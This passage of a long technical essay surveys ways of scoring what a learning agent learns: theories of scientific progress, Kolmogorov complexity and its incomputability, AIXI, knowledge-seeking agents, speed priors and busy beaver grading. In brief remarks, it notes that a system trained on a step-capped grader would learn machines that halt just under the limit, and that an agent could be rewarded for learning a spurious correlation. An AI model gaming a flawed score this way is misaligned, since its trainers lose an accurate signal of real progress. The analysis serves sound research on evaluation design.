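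| Forecast | True and false consequences | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy (Ann) | 64 and 64 | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy (Bob) | 64 and 64 | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 64 and 64 | 3 | 1 |

Logic alone doesn't favour either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" seems artificial to us because it was defined in terms of features we already had words for. But a person who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan", and find our word just as artificial. The choice of vocabulary can reverse the order here, whereas the choice of language in Kolmogorov complexity changes every value by at most a constant.

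Some philosophers answer that certain features really are basic, and that mature physics is our best guide to which ones. This is plausible for mass and charge, but it means that a learner can't calculate its score until it has a good idea of the physics it is supposed to discover. Tichý's answer was that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities, because each comes with its own facts about which possibilities are neighbours. That avoids the contradiction, but it leaves people who use different basic terms with no common standard for comparing their theories. A traveller deciding what to pack has a good reason to count rain and ignore whether the day is Minnesotan, but that reason depends on the decision the traveller has to make.

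### Knowledge or understanding

Another way to value learning is to ask what counts as progress in science. Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argues that it is precisely the accumulation of scientific knowledge. He accepts that researchers who counted and classified billions of grains of sand on a beach would make some progress, though only a little. He doesn't explain why so little, because he intends his account to cover what progress is and not how fast it happens.

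In *Scientific Progress* (2016), Finnur Dellsén argues that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. Memorising an explanation is not enough, because someone who has grasped it can also anticipate what would happen in somewhat different circumstances.

The best objection to Bird is that some knowledge seems to add no progress. Dellsén describes an experiment whose outcome scientists already know to be random. Each time they run it, they learn one more outcome but can't explain or predict anything new. He also describes inexperienced observers who carefully record the time and date of every seagull they see around New York, but not where they were or how many of them were looking. And he cites a satirical paper that reported a real correlation between the number of storks around Berlin and the number of births outside the city's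 hospitals. An agent rewarded for compression progress might save a few bits on old records by using the number of storks to predict births, so it could be rewarded for learning this correlation even though it is a coincidence.

Bird could reply that these discoveries add a very small amount of progress. But then enough seagull records would add more progress than a modest theory, and Dellsén doubts that any journal or funding agency would agree.

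Dellsén also argues that science can progress without gaining knowledge. In 1905 Einstein showed how the motion of molecules would make small particles in a liquid jiggle visibly. He wrote that his information was too imprecise to judge whether this was the Brownian motion that others had observed, and many physicists still doubted that molecules existed. So by a strict standard he didn't know that the theory was true or that the phenomenon was real. A defender of Bird can't simply reply that Einstein at least learned that the theory would explain the motion if both were real. The fourteenth-century scholar Nicole d'Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds, could likewise have learned that some false theory would explain the splitting if both were real, and Bird himself denies that this would be progress.

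Bird objects to accounts like Dellsén's mainly because they count lucky guesses as progress. The French physicist René Blondlot believed on very poor evidence that he had discovered "N-rays", which don't exist. Bird thinks that even if they had existed, Blondlot's belief wouldn't have been progress. Dellsén replies that a runner who takes drugs to get faster does get faster, even if we disapprove, and that Wegener's theory of continental drift would have been progress if geologists had accepted it before the evidence was strong. Rowbottom (2010), in *What scientific progress is not*, also argues that unjustified beliefs can be progress. A trainer can manage the problem of lucky guesses, because a theory that someone has merely guessed will usually fail when the trainer tests its predictions on new cases.

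It is harder to say what counts as "more aspects of the world". Dellsén says studying the sand gives little understanding because we learn hardly anything from it about the world beyond the beach. That seems right, but it is a judgement about which aspects are broad or deep. An agent with the key to Yudkowsky's encryption device can correctly predict a million digits, and if each digit is an aspect, the agent understands a great deal. Treanor's objection to counting sentences applies just as well to counting aspects.

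Dellsén's account would also leave a learner without feedback for long periods. He says that collecting raw data promotes progress but is not itself progress, so a system rewarded only for new understanding would receive no reward while it gathered the observations it needed.

### What a trainer would have to supply

| Account of what is worth learning | What a trainer could score | What someone has to supply first |
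|---|---|---|
| Significance relative to interests | Nothing, until people state their interests | Whose interests count, and how much |
| Value of an experiment | Expected improvement in a choice | The choice, and how good each outcome is |
| Amount of truth | Nothing yet | A measure of the amount |
| Popper's closeness to the truth | Nothing that separates false theories | A language for stating theories |
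| Similarity to the truth | Number or size of mistakes | A question and a list of basic features |
| Accumulated knowledge | Number of things known | A way to count them |
| Increased understanding | Success at predicting new cases | Which predictions to test |

A similarity score seems to require knowing the truth, but a learner can estimate it. In 1977 Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed averaging over the possible answers to a question, each weighted by its probability given the evidence. In terms of distance, the estimate for an answer A is

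E[*d*(A)] = sum over *i* of P(C*ᵢ* | *e*) · *d*(A, C*ᵢ*),

where C*ᵢ* is a possible complete answer, *e* is the evidence, and *d*(A, C*ᵢ*) is how far A would be from the truth if C*ᵢ* were true. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that there are eight planets and 20% likely that there are nine, the answer "eight" has an expected error of 0.2 and the answer "nine" has one of 0.8. A computer can easily calculate this for a short list of answers. But the trainer shouldn't use the learner's own probabilities, because a learner that is certain there are nine planets would expect no error at all.

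To score everything a learner believes, philosophers have proposed adding up its errors on many separate claims:

score = − sum over A of λ_A · (V(A) − P(A))²,

where V(A) is 1 if the claim A is true and 0 if it is false, P(A) is how strongly the learner believes it, and λ_A is a fixed weight. With equal weights, a phone number counts as much as a law of physics. With unequal weights, the score resembles Looks's weighted compression progress, and someone has to choose the weights in the same way.

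The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even then the score ignores how far off a mistake is. With equal weights, a learner that is certain there are nine planets gets the same score as one that is certain there are nine billion. Replacing the squared error with a distance would fix this, but the designer would have to choose the distance as well as the weights.

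## Why the ideal measure cannot be computed

A designer who doesn't want to choose weights and distances could go back to counting bits. If a trainer knew the Kolmogorov complexity of everything an agent had observed, they would know how short the agent's description of those observations could get, and therefore how much the agent still had to learn. But no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and a trainer who approximates it can't tell how far off the approximation is.

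### A program that cannot exist

The proof resembles a puzzle that Bertrand Russell attributed to G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has only fifty-seven letters. If it picks out a number, it defines that number in under sixty letters, which is a contradiction.

One can dismiss the puzzle because "definable" is vague, but the length of a program is precise. Suppose a program of a million bits could calculate K(*x*) for any string *x* (the numbers are invented). A second program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with a complexity of at least two million bits. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs shorter than two million bits. The search instructions might add a thousand bits, making the second program just over a million bits long.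 Yet it would print a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print, so the program that calculates K(*x*) can't exist.

A longer program for K wouldn't help, because the search could use a higher target. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives the general argument in one line. To find the first string with a complexity of at least 2*n*, the search program needs to contain the number *n*, which takes at most *n* bits, and some fixed code of *c* bits. So if K were computable, then

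2*n* ≤ *n* + *c*,

which is false as soon as *n* is larger than *c*.

The complexity of particular strings can still be known, but a program that never gives a wrong value can give the right one for only finitely many strings. This is implied by a stronger result from a 1970 paper by Zvonkin and Levin, which Vitányi reproduces. The complexity of a string of *n* digits takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For some strings of every length, a program that can read the whole string still needs all but a constant number of those bits as extra information to compute the complexity.

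### What nobody can prove

Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, applied this kind of reasoning to mathematical proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Chaitin proved that every formal system that proves only true statements about complexity has a limit *L* such that it cannot prove K(*x*) > *L* for any particular string *x*.

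To see why, suppose the axioms, the proof checker and a search program take up 5,000 bits in total, and *L* is 10,000. The program goes through all possible proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that some string has a complexity above 10,000, it prints that string and stops. But then a 5,000-bit program would have printed a string that needs a program of more than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Since the system proves only true statements, the search never finds such a proof.

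Chaitin pointed out in an early note that almost all strings have a complexity above the limit. Nearly every file of a million coin flips has a complexity close to a million bits, but you can't prove that any particular file's complexity exceeds the limit, which is perhaps a few thousand bits. A stronger set of axioms doesn't necessarily have a higher limit, because the limit also depends on how you encode programs.

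An agent can prove to a trainer that it has found a shorter description of the data by running the description and showing that the output matches the data, but it generally can't prove that no shorter description exists.

A trainer who knows where the data came from can do better. If the trainer generated the data by flipping coins, they can safely bet that the agent has nothing more to find. Vitányi cites work that extends this idea to other sources. A trainer who knows that the data come from a certain class of models can construct a computable estimate of their complexity. The probability that the estimate is wrong by more than *k* bits falls exponentially with *k*. But that work didn't give any concrete classes of models, and a trainer who already knew the right class for the whole world would have little need for an agent to explore it.

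### How far the estimate still has to fall

A computer can still approximate K from above, by running all the candidate programs in parallel and keeping the shortest one that has printed *x* so far. There are finitely many candidates, because the shortest program can't be longer than one that contains *x* and prints it.

No test can show when the search has finished, because a program could then run the search until the test succeeded and read off K(*x*), which is impossible. The trainer also cannot get a useful range by adding estimates that approach K from below. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (2020) relies on the well-known result that if a program produces rising estimates that never exceed the true complexity, then some fixed number bounds its estimates for all strings, however complex.

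Choosing a long running time in advance doesn't help either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a graph that plots the length of the shortest program found so far against running time. The line drops whenever the search finds a shorter program. The last drop comes after about BB(*m*) steps, where *m* is the string's sophistication and BB is the busy beaver function. BB grows faster than any computable function, so any computable rule for when to stop will stop too early on some strings.

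However, Vitányi describes results by several groups showing that a computer can quickly produce a fairly short list of candidate programs, at least one of which describes *x* in almost the fewest possible bits. The length of the list grows with the square of the length of *x*, so for a million digits it would contain something like a trillion candidates, a tiny fraction of all the programs of that length. But the trainer still has to run the candidates to find out which ones print *x*, and some may never halt.

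### Progress as a difference

The shortest description of a fixed history never changes, so an ideal measure of progress has to compare what an agent knew at two different times. Suppose the agent keeps notes. A natural definition is

*ideal progress* = K(*x* | *old notes*) − K(*x* | *new notes*),

where *x* is some body of data about the world and K(*x* | *notes*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* if it can read the notes. Better notes make *x* easier to describe. A computer can approximate each term from above, but it can't approximate their difference that way, because a lower estimate for the old notes reduces the progress and a lower estimate for the new notes increases it. The table gives an invented example.

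| Search so far | Shortest program using old notes | Shortest program using new notes | Estimated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |
| A day | 1,000,000 bits | 400,000 bits | 600,000 bits |
| A month | 350,000 bits | 400,000 bits | −50,000 bits |
| A year | 350,000 bits | 300,000 bits | 50,000 bits |

After a day of searching, the trainer would give the agent a large reward. After a month, the trainer would find that the old notes already contained everything needed for a short description, which the earlier search had missed, and would want to take the reward back. After a year, the trainer would want to give a small part of it back to the agent.

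No method avoids this in every case. Suppose the agent's notes start blank and the agent copies *x* into them. A program with the new notes only has to copy *x* from them, so the ideal progress is K(*x*), up to a constant. A program that could approximate progress from below could also approximate K from below, which is impossible. Now suppose the agent has *x* in its notes and loses them. The progress is then about −K(*x*), and approximating it from above would again mean approximating K from below.

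The estimates eventually settle. Each term is a whole number that can fall only finitely many times, so the difference between the terms also stops changing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state the general rule that sums, differences and products of limit-computable functions are limit-computable.

The normalized information distance, a well-known measure of similarity, has the same problem. It is the number of bits needed to turn one file into another, in whichever direction needs more, divided by the complexity of the more complex file. *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* (2009) notes that the distance is limit-computable because it is a ratio of two quantities that can each be approximated from above. *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable* (2010) proves that no program can approximate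 the ratio from either above or below. In practice, researchers replace K with the length of the file after ordinary compression, which makes the distance easy to calculate. Compression progress uses a similar substitution, with the agent's own compressor in place of the shortest program.

### Small gains and remaining gains

Even a trainer who knew K exactly should ignore small differences, because K depends on the programming language. If a 1,000-bit program can translate between two languages, the complexity of a string can differ by up to 1,000 bits from one language to the other. Progress involves two complexities, so it can differ by up to 2,000 bits. A gain of 300 bits in one language might therefore be a loss of 300 in the other, but a gain of 500,000 bits would be a gain in both.

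Vitányi uses this point to criticise a popular way of estimating the complexity of very short strings, which counts how often small simulated computers print them. The estimates are below about 20 bits, but the theorem that justifies the method holds only up to a constant, which he thinks is much larger than 100 bits. A constant is also guaranteed only for a reasonable choice of language. A computer that accepted only programs typed out twice could still run everything, but every complexity would double.

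An agent doesn't need K to work out how much it has already gained, such as 700,000 bits if the description of its history has shrunk from a million bits to 300,000. What it can't calculate is

*remaining gain* = *length of its current description* − K(*history*).

If an agent's current description of its history is 300,000 bits long and a search finds a 250,000-bit program for the same history, the agent had at least 50,000 bits left to save. A further search could raise that figure but never lower it. The only general upper limit is the trivial one, the full 300,000 bits. A trainer can therefore discover that an agent stopped learning too early, but can't confirm that it was right to stop.

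The progress scores measure only past learning, which is a problem for an agent that has to decide where to spend its time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber conclude that the agent has to predict its future gains.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Mathematicians have also used program length to describe how an ideal learner would behave. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence of digits. Imagine giving a computer a random program, with a coin flip deciding each bit. The probability that it prints something beginning with the string *x* is

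M(*x*) = sum over *p* of 2^(−length of *p*),

where *p* ranges over the programs whose output begins with *x*. A ten-bit program has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and a twenty-bit program has about one in a million, so short programs count for much more. To predict whether the next digit will be 1, Solomonoff's learner divides M(*x*1) by M(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* with a 1 added at the end.

If someone who knows the true source of the data would make *E* errors, this learner is expected to make at most about *E* plus a multiple of √*E*. It needs no list of likely patterns, because it already includes every pattern that a program can produce.

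No program can calculate M. If one could, a second program could use it to print, at every step, whichever digit M makes less likely. A learner that predicts with M would be wrong every time. But a program produces this sequence, so the learner should make only finitely many errors on it. So no computable learner can eventually predict every computable sequence.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter extended the idea to agents that act on an environment, receive an observation and sometimes a reward after each action, and try to maximise the sum of their future rewards. His agent AIXI considers every environment that a program can approximate from below, and weights each one by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the environment's shortest description. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still calls AIXI the best understood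 formal limit of machine intelligence.

Shane Legg and Hutter used similar weights to define a measure of intelligence, which is roughly

*intelligence of an agent* = sum over *μ* of 2^(−K(*μ*)) · V(*μ*),

where *μ* is a computable environment and V(*μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones. This is an evaluation function in the sense used here, and nobody can compute it, because it requires the complexity of infinitely many environments. It also counts learning only when learning leads to reward.

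### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposes an agent that needs no teacher or reward. Its goal is to explore its world completely and as well as possible. This is probably the closest anyone has come to writing down "learn as much as possible" as an objective for an ideal agent.

Researchers have studied two main versions. An entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected surprisal of its future observations, and an information-seeking agent maximises its expected information gain:

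*entropy-seeking value* = E[ log₂(1/ξ(*e*)) ]

*information-seeking value* = E[ log₂(ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*)) ].

Here *e* stands for the future observations, ν(*e*) is their probability in one possible environment, and ξ(*e*) is their average probability over all the environments the agent considers, using its current weights. E is the average over the environments and observations the agent expects.

Suppose the agent can look at a screen of static or open a door. The static consists of eight random binary digits, and every possible environment gives each pattern a probability of 1/256. A light behind the door is on in half of the possible environments (by weight) and off in the rest. For the entropy-seeking agent, looking at the screen has a value of log₂ 256, or 8 bits, and opening the door has a value of 1 bit, so it watches the static. For the information-seeking agent, the static has no value,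 because ν(*e*) and ξ(*e*) are equal and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. Opening the door still has a value of 1 bit, so this agent opens it.

*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a simulated grid with a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position. Two kinds of entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that their information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and avoids traps it could never escape. By contrast, an agent like AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's method, learns what follows from its own choices, but generally not what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

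The entropy-seeking agent has another weakness, which comes from M itself. Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of the possible next digits add up to less than one. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible worlds, which we can describe with two levers. Lever A has a 10% chance of showing a digit, which is 0 in one world and 1 in the other. Lever B has a 50% chance of showing a 0 in both worlds. If nothing appears, the world has ended. Only lever A can tell the agent which world it is in. But the formula gives

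A: 2 · 0.05 · log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43 bits

B: 0.5 · log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits,

so the agent pulls lever B and learns nothing. The solution is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, after which A is worth 1 bit and B is worth nothing.

The information-seeking agent solves the noisy-television problem in theory, but not the problem of trivial knowledge. If it knows none of the numbers in a phone book of random numbers, the value it places on reading the book will equal the total number of bits of information they contain.

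### How far the ideal learners are from computable

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to classify problems that no program can solve. They rank each problem by how many unlimited searches it requires, one inside another. The question of whether a program halts on one particular input involves a single search, for a number of steps after which the program stops. The question of whether it halts on every input is one level higher, because it involves such a search for each of infinitely many inputs.

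A halting oracle is an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. A computer with one can calculate the limit-computable functions. To calculate functions at the next level of uncomputability, it would need a stronger oracle that can tell whether programs using the first oracle halt. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has a chapter on the subject.

Leike and Hutter placed AIXI, the knowledge-seeking agents and several versions of Solomonoff induction in this hierarchy. In the table, a nearly optimal agent is one whose expected result is within some small margin of the best possible. The results for knowledge-seeking agents assume that the agents plan only up to a finite time.

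| What one wants to calculate | Position in the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| M(*x*), the probability of a string | Approximable from below |
| Solomonoff's prediction of what follows *x* | Limit-computable, but approximable from neither side |
| The same prediction, leaving out programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable, at least for some choices of computer |
| The action of a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking agent | Limit-computable |
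| The action of an optimal knowledge-seeking agent | At most one level above limit-computable |
| The action of AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it | Not limit-computable |

Running all programs in parallel, and adding the probability of each one once its output begins with *x*, gives a rising estimate that approaches M from below. A prediction divides one such estimate by another, so it can rise or fall even though both estimates only rise. The same is true of the difference between two such estimates.

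Much of the difficulty for the agents comes from requiring exact optimality. If two actions have exactly equal values, the agent can estimate those values more and more precisely, but no finite amount of calculation will show that they are equal, and which estimate is higher may keep changing. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can pick either. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, used this to construct a nearly optimal version of AIXI that is limit-computable. They also had to change Hutter's definition of value, which in effect assumed that the agent would survive forever.

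Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent has to be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it and it couldn't guide practical research. By this standard, the knowledge-seeking agents are acceptable ideals. But the standard is weak, because more calculation may reverse the agent's choice. They left open whether an optimal knowledge-seeking agent is also limit-computable, and expected that it isn't.

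Knowledge-seeking can also be one part of an agent's design. AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct a bad initial bias, so Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, which seeks information for a while whenever it expects to gain enough, and otherwise seeks reward. With suitable discounting of future rewards, the gap between its results and the best possible results shrinks to zero on average. Leike and Hutter built a limit-computable version.

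*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers what happens when several AIXI agents share an environment. AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way. An environment that contains a second AIXI may therefore be missing from the first one's list of possibilities. The first agent's predictions may then never become accurate, and the agents may never reach an equilibrium in which each responds nearly as well as possible to the others.

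*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's external rewards with a more general function that assigns a value to the agent's whole history. An optimal agent still exists if that function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference. But the change may make it impossible to approximate the expected value from below, depending on whether that value can be written as a Choquet integral, a kind of average that works even when probabilities don't add up normally.

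### Putting a price on time

The simplest way to get a computable measure is to limit running time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber write Kʳ(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *r* steps. A computer can find this length by running every candidate program for *r* steps, with no need to wait longer. But someone has to choose *r*, and the measure ignores any pattern that takes even one step more than *r* to calculate.

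Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, avoids a fixed limit by charging for time:

Kt(*x*) = min over *p* of [ length of *p* + log₂(*t*) ],

where *t* is the number of steps the program *p* takes to print *x*. Under this charge, which Schmidhuber's second version of compression progress also uses, a program that calculates pi in a trillion steps pays only about 40 bits for its time.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search that works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program of up to *i* bits, and gives a program of length ℓ 2^(*i*−ℓ) steps. A program finishes in phase *i* only if its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most *i*. When *x* first appears, the search has therefore already tried every program with a lower total, and it can stop. It always stops eventually, because a program that simply contains *x* has a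 total only a little more than the length of *x*. The search for K has no such signal to tell it when to stop.

The price is an enormous amount of computation. The first *k* phases take

2^(*k*+1) · (*k* − 1) + 2

steps. If Kt is 40, that is about 86 trillion steps, which a large computer can manage. If Kt is 100, a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about eight million years. Most useful programs are much longer than 100 bits. In theory, scoring an agent with exact values of Kt would make Yudkowsky's encryption device nearly worthless to it, but with a 256-bit key, the search would take more than 2²⁵⁶ steps.

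Schmidhuber applied a similar charge to Solomonoff's method in 2002. His speed prior gives less probability to strings that take a long time to compute. Filan and colleagues compared it with a variant based directly on Kt, in which a program of length ℓ that takes *t* steps has a weight of

2^(−ℓ) / *t*.

A program that takes a thousand steps gets a thousand times the weight of an equally long program that takes a million. Schmidhuber's version penalises length more heavily, giving a program of length ℓ that runs for *t* steps a weight of roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/*t*.

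Both versions are computable and can still learn. On a sequence that some program can print in polynomial time, the number of errors each makes grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. The Kt version also works when the source is partly random, as long as a computer can estimate its probabilities in polynomial time. After *n* predictions, its extra errors grow no faster than √(*n* log *n*), so they are a shrinking share of its predictions. Nobody has proved the same for Schmidhuber's version, and Filan and colleagues suspect it isn't true.

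| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant based on Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on sequences that a polynomial-time program prints | Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
| Sources that are partly random | Unknown | Extra errors at most about √(*n* log *n*) |
| Time to approximate, for any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to approximate, on a sequence that a polynomial-time program prints | Polynomial | Exponential |

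Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which for *n* = 10 is a number with 309 digits. These are upper limits on the running time, and faster methods may exist. But Filan and colleagues prove that neither version can be approximated in polynomial time for every string, by the same argument that shows M is incomputable. If a polynomial-time program could approximate either version, another polynomial-time program could always print the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor would then be wrong at every step on a sequence it should learn.

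In 1989 Vladimir Vovk showed how to build a polynomial-time learner by fixing in advance how complicated the sources may be and how long it may take to calculate their probabilities. The learner predicts well for every source within those limits. But if the designer allows *n*² steps and finding the pattern takes *n*³, the learner is not guaranteed to ever find it. The variant based on Kt needs no such limit, so it can learn more but takes too much computation to run.

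## Getting feedback from an evaluation that never finishes

A trainer who can't finish an evaluation may still be able to use part of it. Some candidates may receive a final score early, and the trainer may have to act on estimates for the others. For example, people have competed in the busy beaver contest for decades, although no program can score every entry.

### A score that arrives when a program halts

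The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the contest in 1962 to give a simple example of an uncomputable function. The entries are Turing machines, simple computers that work on an endless tape of 0s and 1s. At each step a machine reads one digit, writes a digit in its place, moves left or right, and switches to one of its states or halts. A five-state machine has ten instructions, one for each combination of state and digit. Every machine starts on a tape of 0s. Its score is the number of steps before it halts, and a machine that never halts scores nothing.

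The highest scores for machines with one, two, three and four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for the highest five-state score. In 1983 Uwe Schult won a two-day competition in Dortmund with a machine that halts after 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870. Once a machine had halted, its score was certain, because anyone could run it again and count the steps. But nobody knew whether 47,176,870 was the maximum, since a machine that was still running might halt later.

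Suppose a grader saves time by stopping every machine after a fixed number of steps.

| Machine | Score if the grader stops at 100,000 steps | At 1 million | At 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schult's | 0 | 134,467 | 134,467 |
| Marxen and Buntrock's | 0 | 0 | 47,176,870 |
| One that never halts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of a million steps, the grader gives the champion no credit and ranks Schult's machine above it. A system trained on these scores would learn to build machines that run for a long time but stop before the limit.

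The grader could instead keep every machine running and score each one when it halts. It would then never have to take a score back, just as a trainer never has to take back credit for a shorter description of some data. But it could not penalise a bad machine, because a future champion can look the same as a machine that will run forever until the champion halts. The wait for a score also has no computable upper limit, because the longest wait for machines with a given number of states is a version of the busy beaver function.

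A proof that a machine never halts would let the grader stop waiting. In the simplest case, a machine returns to exactly the same state, tape and position, so it must repeat itself forever. More generally, one can describe a set of situations that the machine can never leave and in which it never halts.

In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state result, predicted that nobody would ever prove that 47,176,870 was the maximum for five states. An online collaboration began working on the problem in 2022, and in spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof written for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. There are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, five-state machines, but leaving out redundant ones reduced the number to 181,385,789. The proof establishes whether each of these halts.

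Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, it would take more than 10²⁶ years to reach the loop, so running the machine step by step was not a practical way to find it.

The grader can now score every five-state machine correctly by stopping after 47,176,870 steps, because any machine still running then will never halt. But someone had to find that limit first, and no program can find it for every number of states, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

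Nobody knows the maximum for six states. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the best known six-state machine runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could run the machine to the end, so the evidence for its score has to be a mathematical argument. A trainer could therefore ask an agent to supply a proof with each entry, since proofs are usually much quicker to check than to find. But some true scores have no proof, and the maximum for 748 states cannot be proved from the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, provided that they are consistent.

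### Evolution with an oracle

With a halting oracle, the grader could immediately identify the machines that halt and wait only for those. Chaitin, who proved the limit on proofs of complexity, used an oracle in a mathematical model of evolution and called the subject metabiology. In *Algorithmic information theory*, he had earlier said he wanted to build a model world in which one can prove that life must develop with high probability, even if that world isn't exactly like ours.

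*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) describes his model, in which the organisms are programs. The first organism is an empty program. Each mutation is a randomly chosen program that takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one. In one version, organisms compete to approximate the busy beaver function. The model needs an oracle because a mutation, or the organism it produces, might run forever.

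Another version measures fitness by how closely an organism approximates the number Ω, which *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) considers more manageable. Ω is the probability that a random program halts, if a coin flip decides each bit:

Ω = sum over halting programs *p* of 2^(−length of *p*).

We can think of an organism as a number below Ω, starting at zero. A mutation adds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or some smaller power of 1/2, and the oracle accepts the result only if it is still below Ω. Suppose, for example, that Ω is 0.7. Adding 1/2 gives 0.5, which the oracle accepts. Adding 1/4 would then give 0.75, which it rejects. Adding 1/8 instead gives 0.625, and adding another 1/16 gives 0.6875. The oracle accepts both. After these four attempts, the organism is within 1/16 of Ω.

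An organism comes within 1/2ᴺ of Ω once the additions 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/2ᴺ have been tried in that order. Other mutations in between don't matter, because the oracle prevents the organism from moving away from Ω. A designer who knew the right order would therefore need *N* attempts.

Random mutations take longer. A program that adds 1/2ᵏ has to specify *k*, which takes about log₂ *k* bits, so such a mutation occurs roughly once in *k* attempts. The waiting times add up to about 1 + 2 + … + *N*, or *N*²/2, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) gives the expected time as *N*² multiplied by a power of log *N*, compared with exponential time for uniformly random mutations.

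| Method | Attempts needed for *N* bits of Ω | For *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search, starting again each time | about 2ᴺ | a number with 302 digits |
| Cumulative evolution | about *N*², times logarithmic factors | millions |
| Directed design | *N* | 1,000 |

Chaitin took the small gap between evolution and design as evidence that Darwinian evolution is adequate. The comparison does show how much it helps to keep partial successes. But all three methods rely on the oracle to recognise a success, and the oracle also supplies the information that the organism acquires. The designer asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and learns 1,000 bits of Ω. A much shorter program could not have produced those bits, and the designer's list of mutations doesn't contain them. The model therefore assumes much of the answer to how random variation and selection can create something new.

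A defender could reply that natural selection also comes from outside the organism. A bird doesn't have to calculate its own fitness, because the environment determines whether it survives. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the test is external, but survival only depends on what happens in a finite time, so it can't show whether a process would go on forever.

A computer with enough time can give some of the oracle's answers. Like Solomonoff's M, Ω is a sum that can be approximated from below, so the computer can eventually confirm that 0.5 is below Ω. It can never reject 0.75 this way, because the total might still rise. Even the confirmations take impractically long, because the total doesn't reach the first *N* bits of Ω until every program of up to *N* bits that will ever halt has halted.

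If the computer counted only programs that halt within a million steps, the organism would approach the total for those programs and then be unable to improve further. With Ω as the target, evolution never runs out of improvements. *Algorithmically probable mutations* reports that, under a formal definition from earlier work, no decidable system with computable dynamics can achieve open-ended evolution. The uncomputable part of Chaitin's model is therefore essential by that definition, so theorists have a good reason to include it, although this doesn't help anyone build it.

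According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), simulated organisms in later experiments adapted faster when mutations came from random programs than when mutations changed uniformly random points. These results support Chaitin's choice of mutations but not his test of fitness, which needs a halting oracle that no experiment can include.

### Betting on a digit of pi

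A trainer without an oracle can use an estimate and revise it as more computation finishes, but ordinary probability theory gives little guidance on what that estimate should be. For example, if you haven't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi, the sensible probability that it is a 7 is 10%, but this breaks the rules of probability. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the rules require you to be at least as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If it isn't, the rules require a probability of zero.

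*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that allows for limited computing time. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a probability of 10% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 10 cents. Each day the reasoner announces new prices, and a slow theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences.

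A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares, and it must be possible to calculate the trader's strategy for day *n* in polynomial time. The trader's net worth on day *n* is

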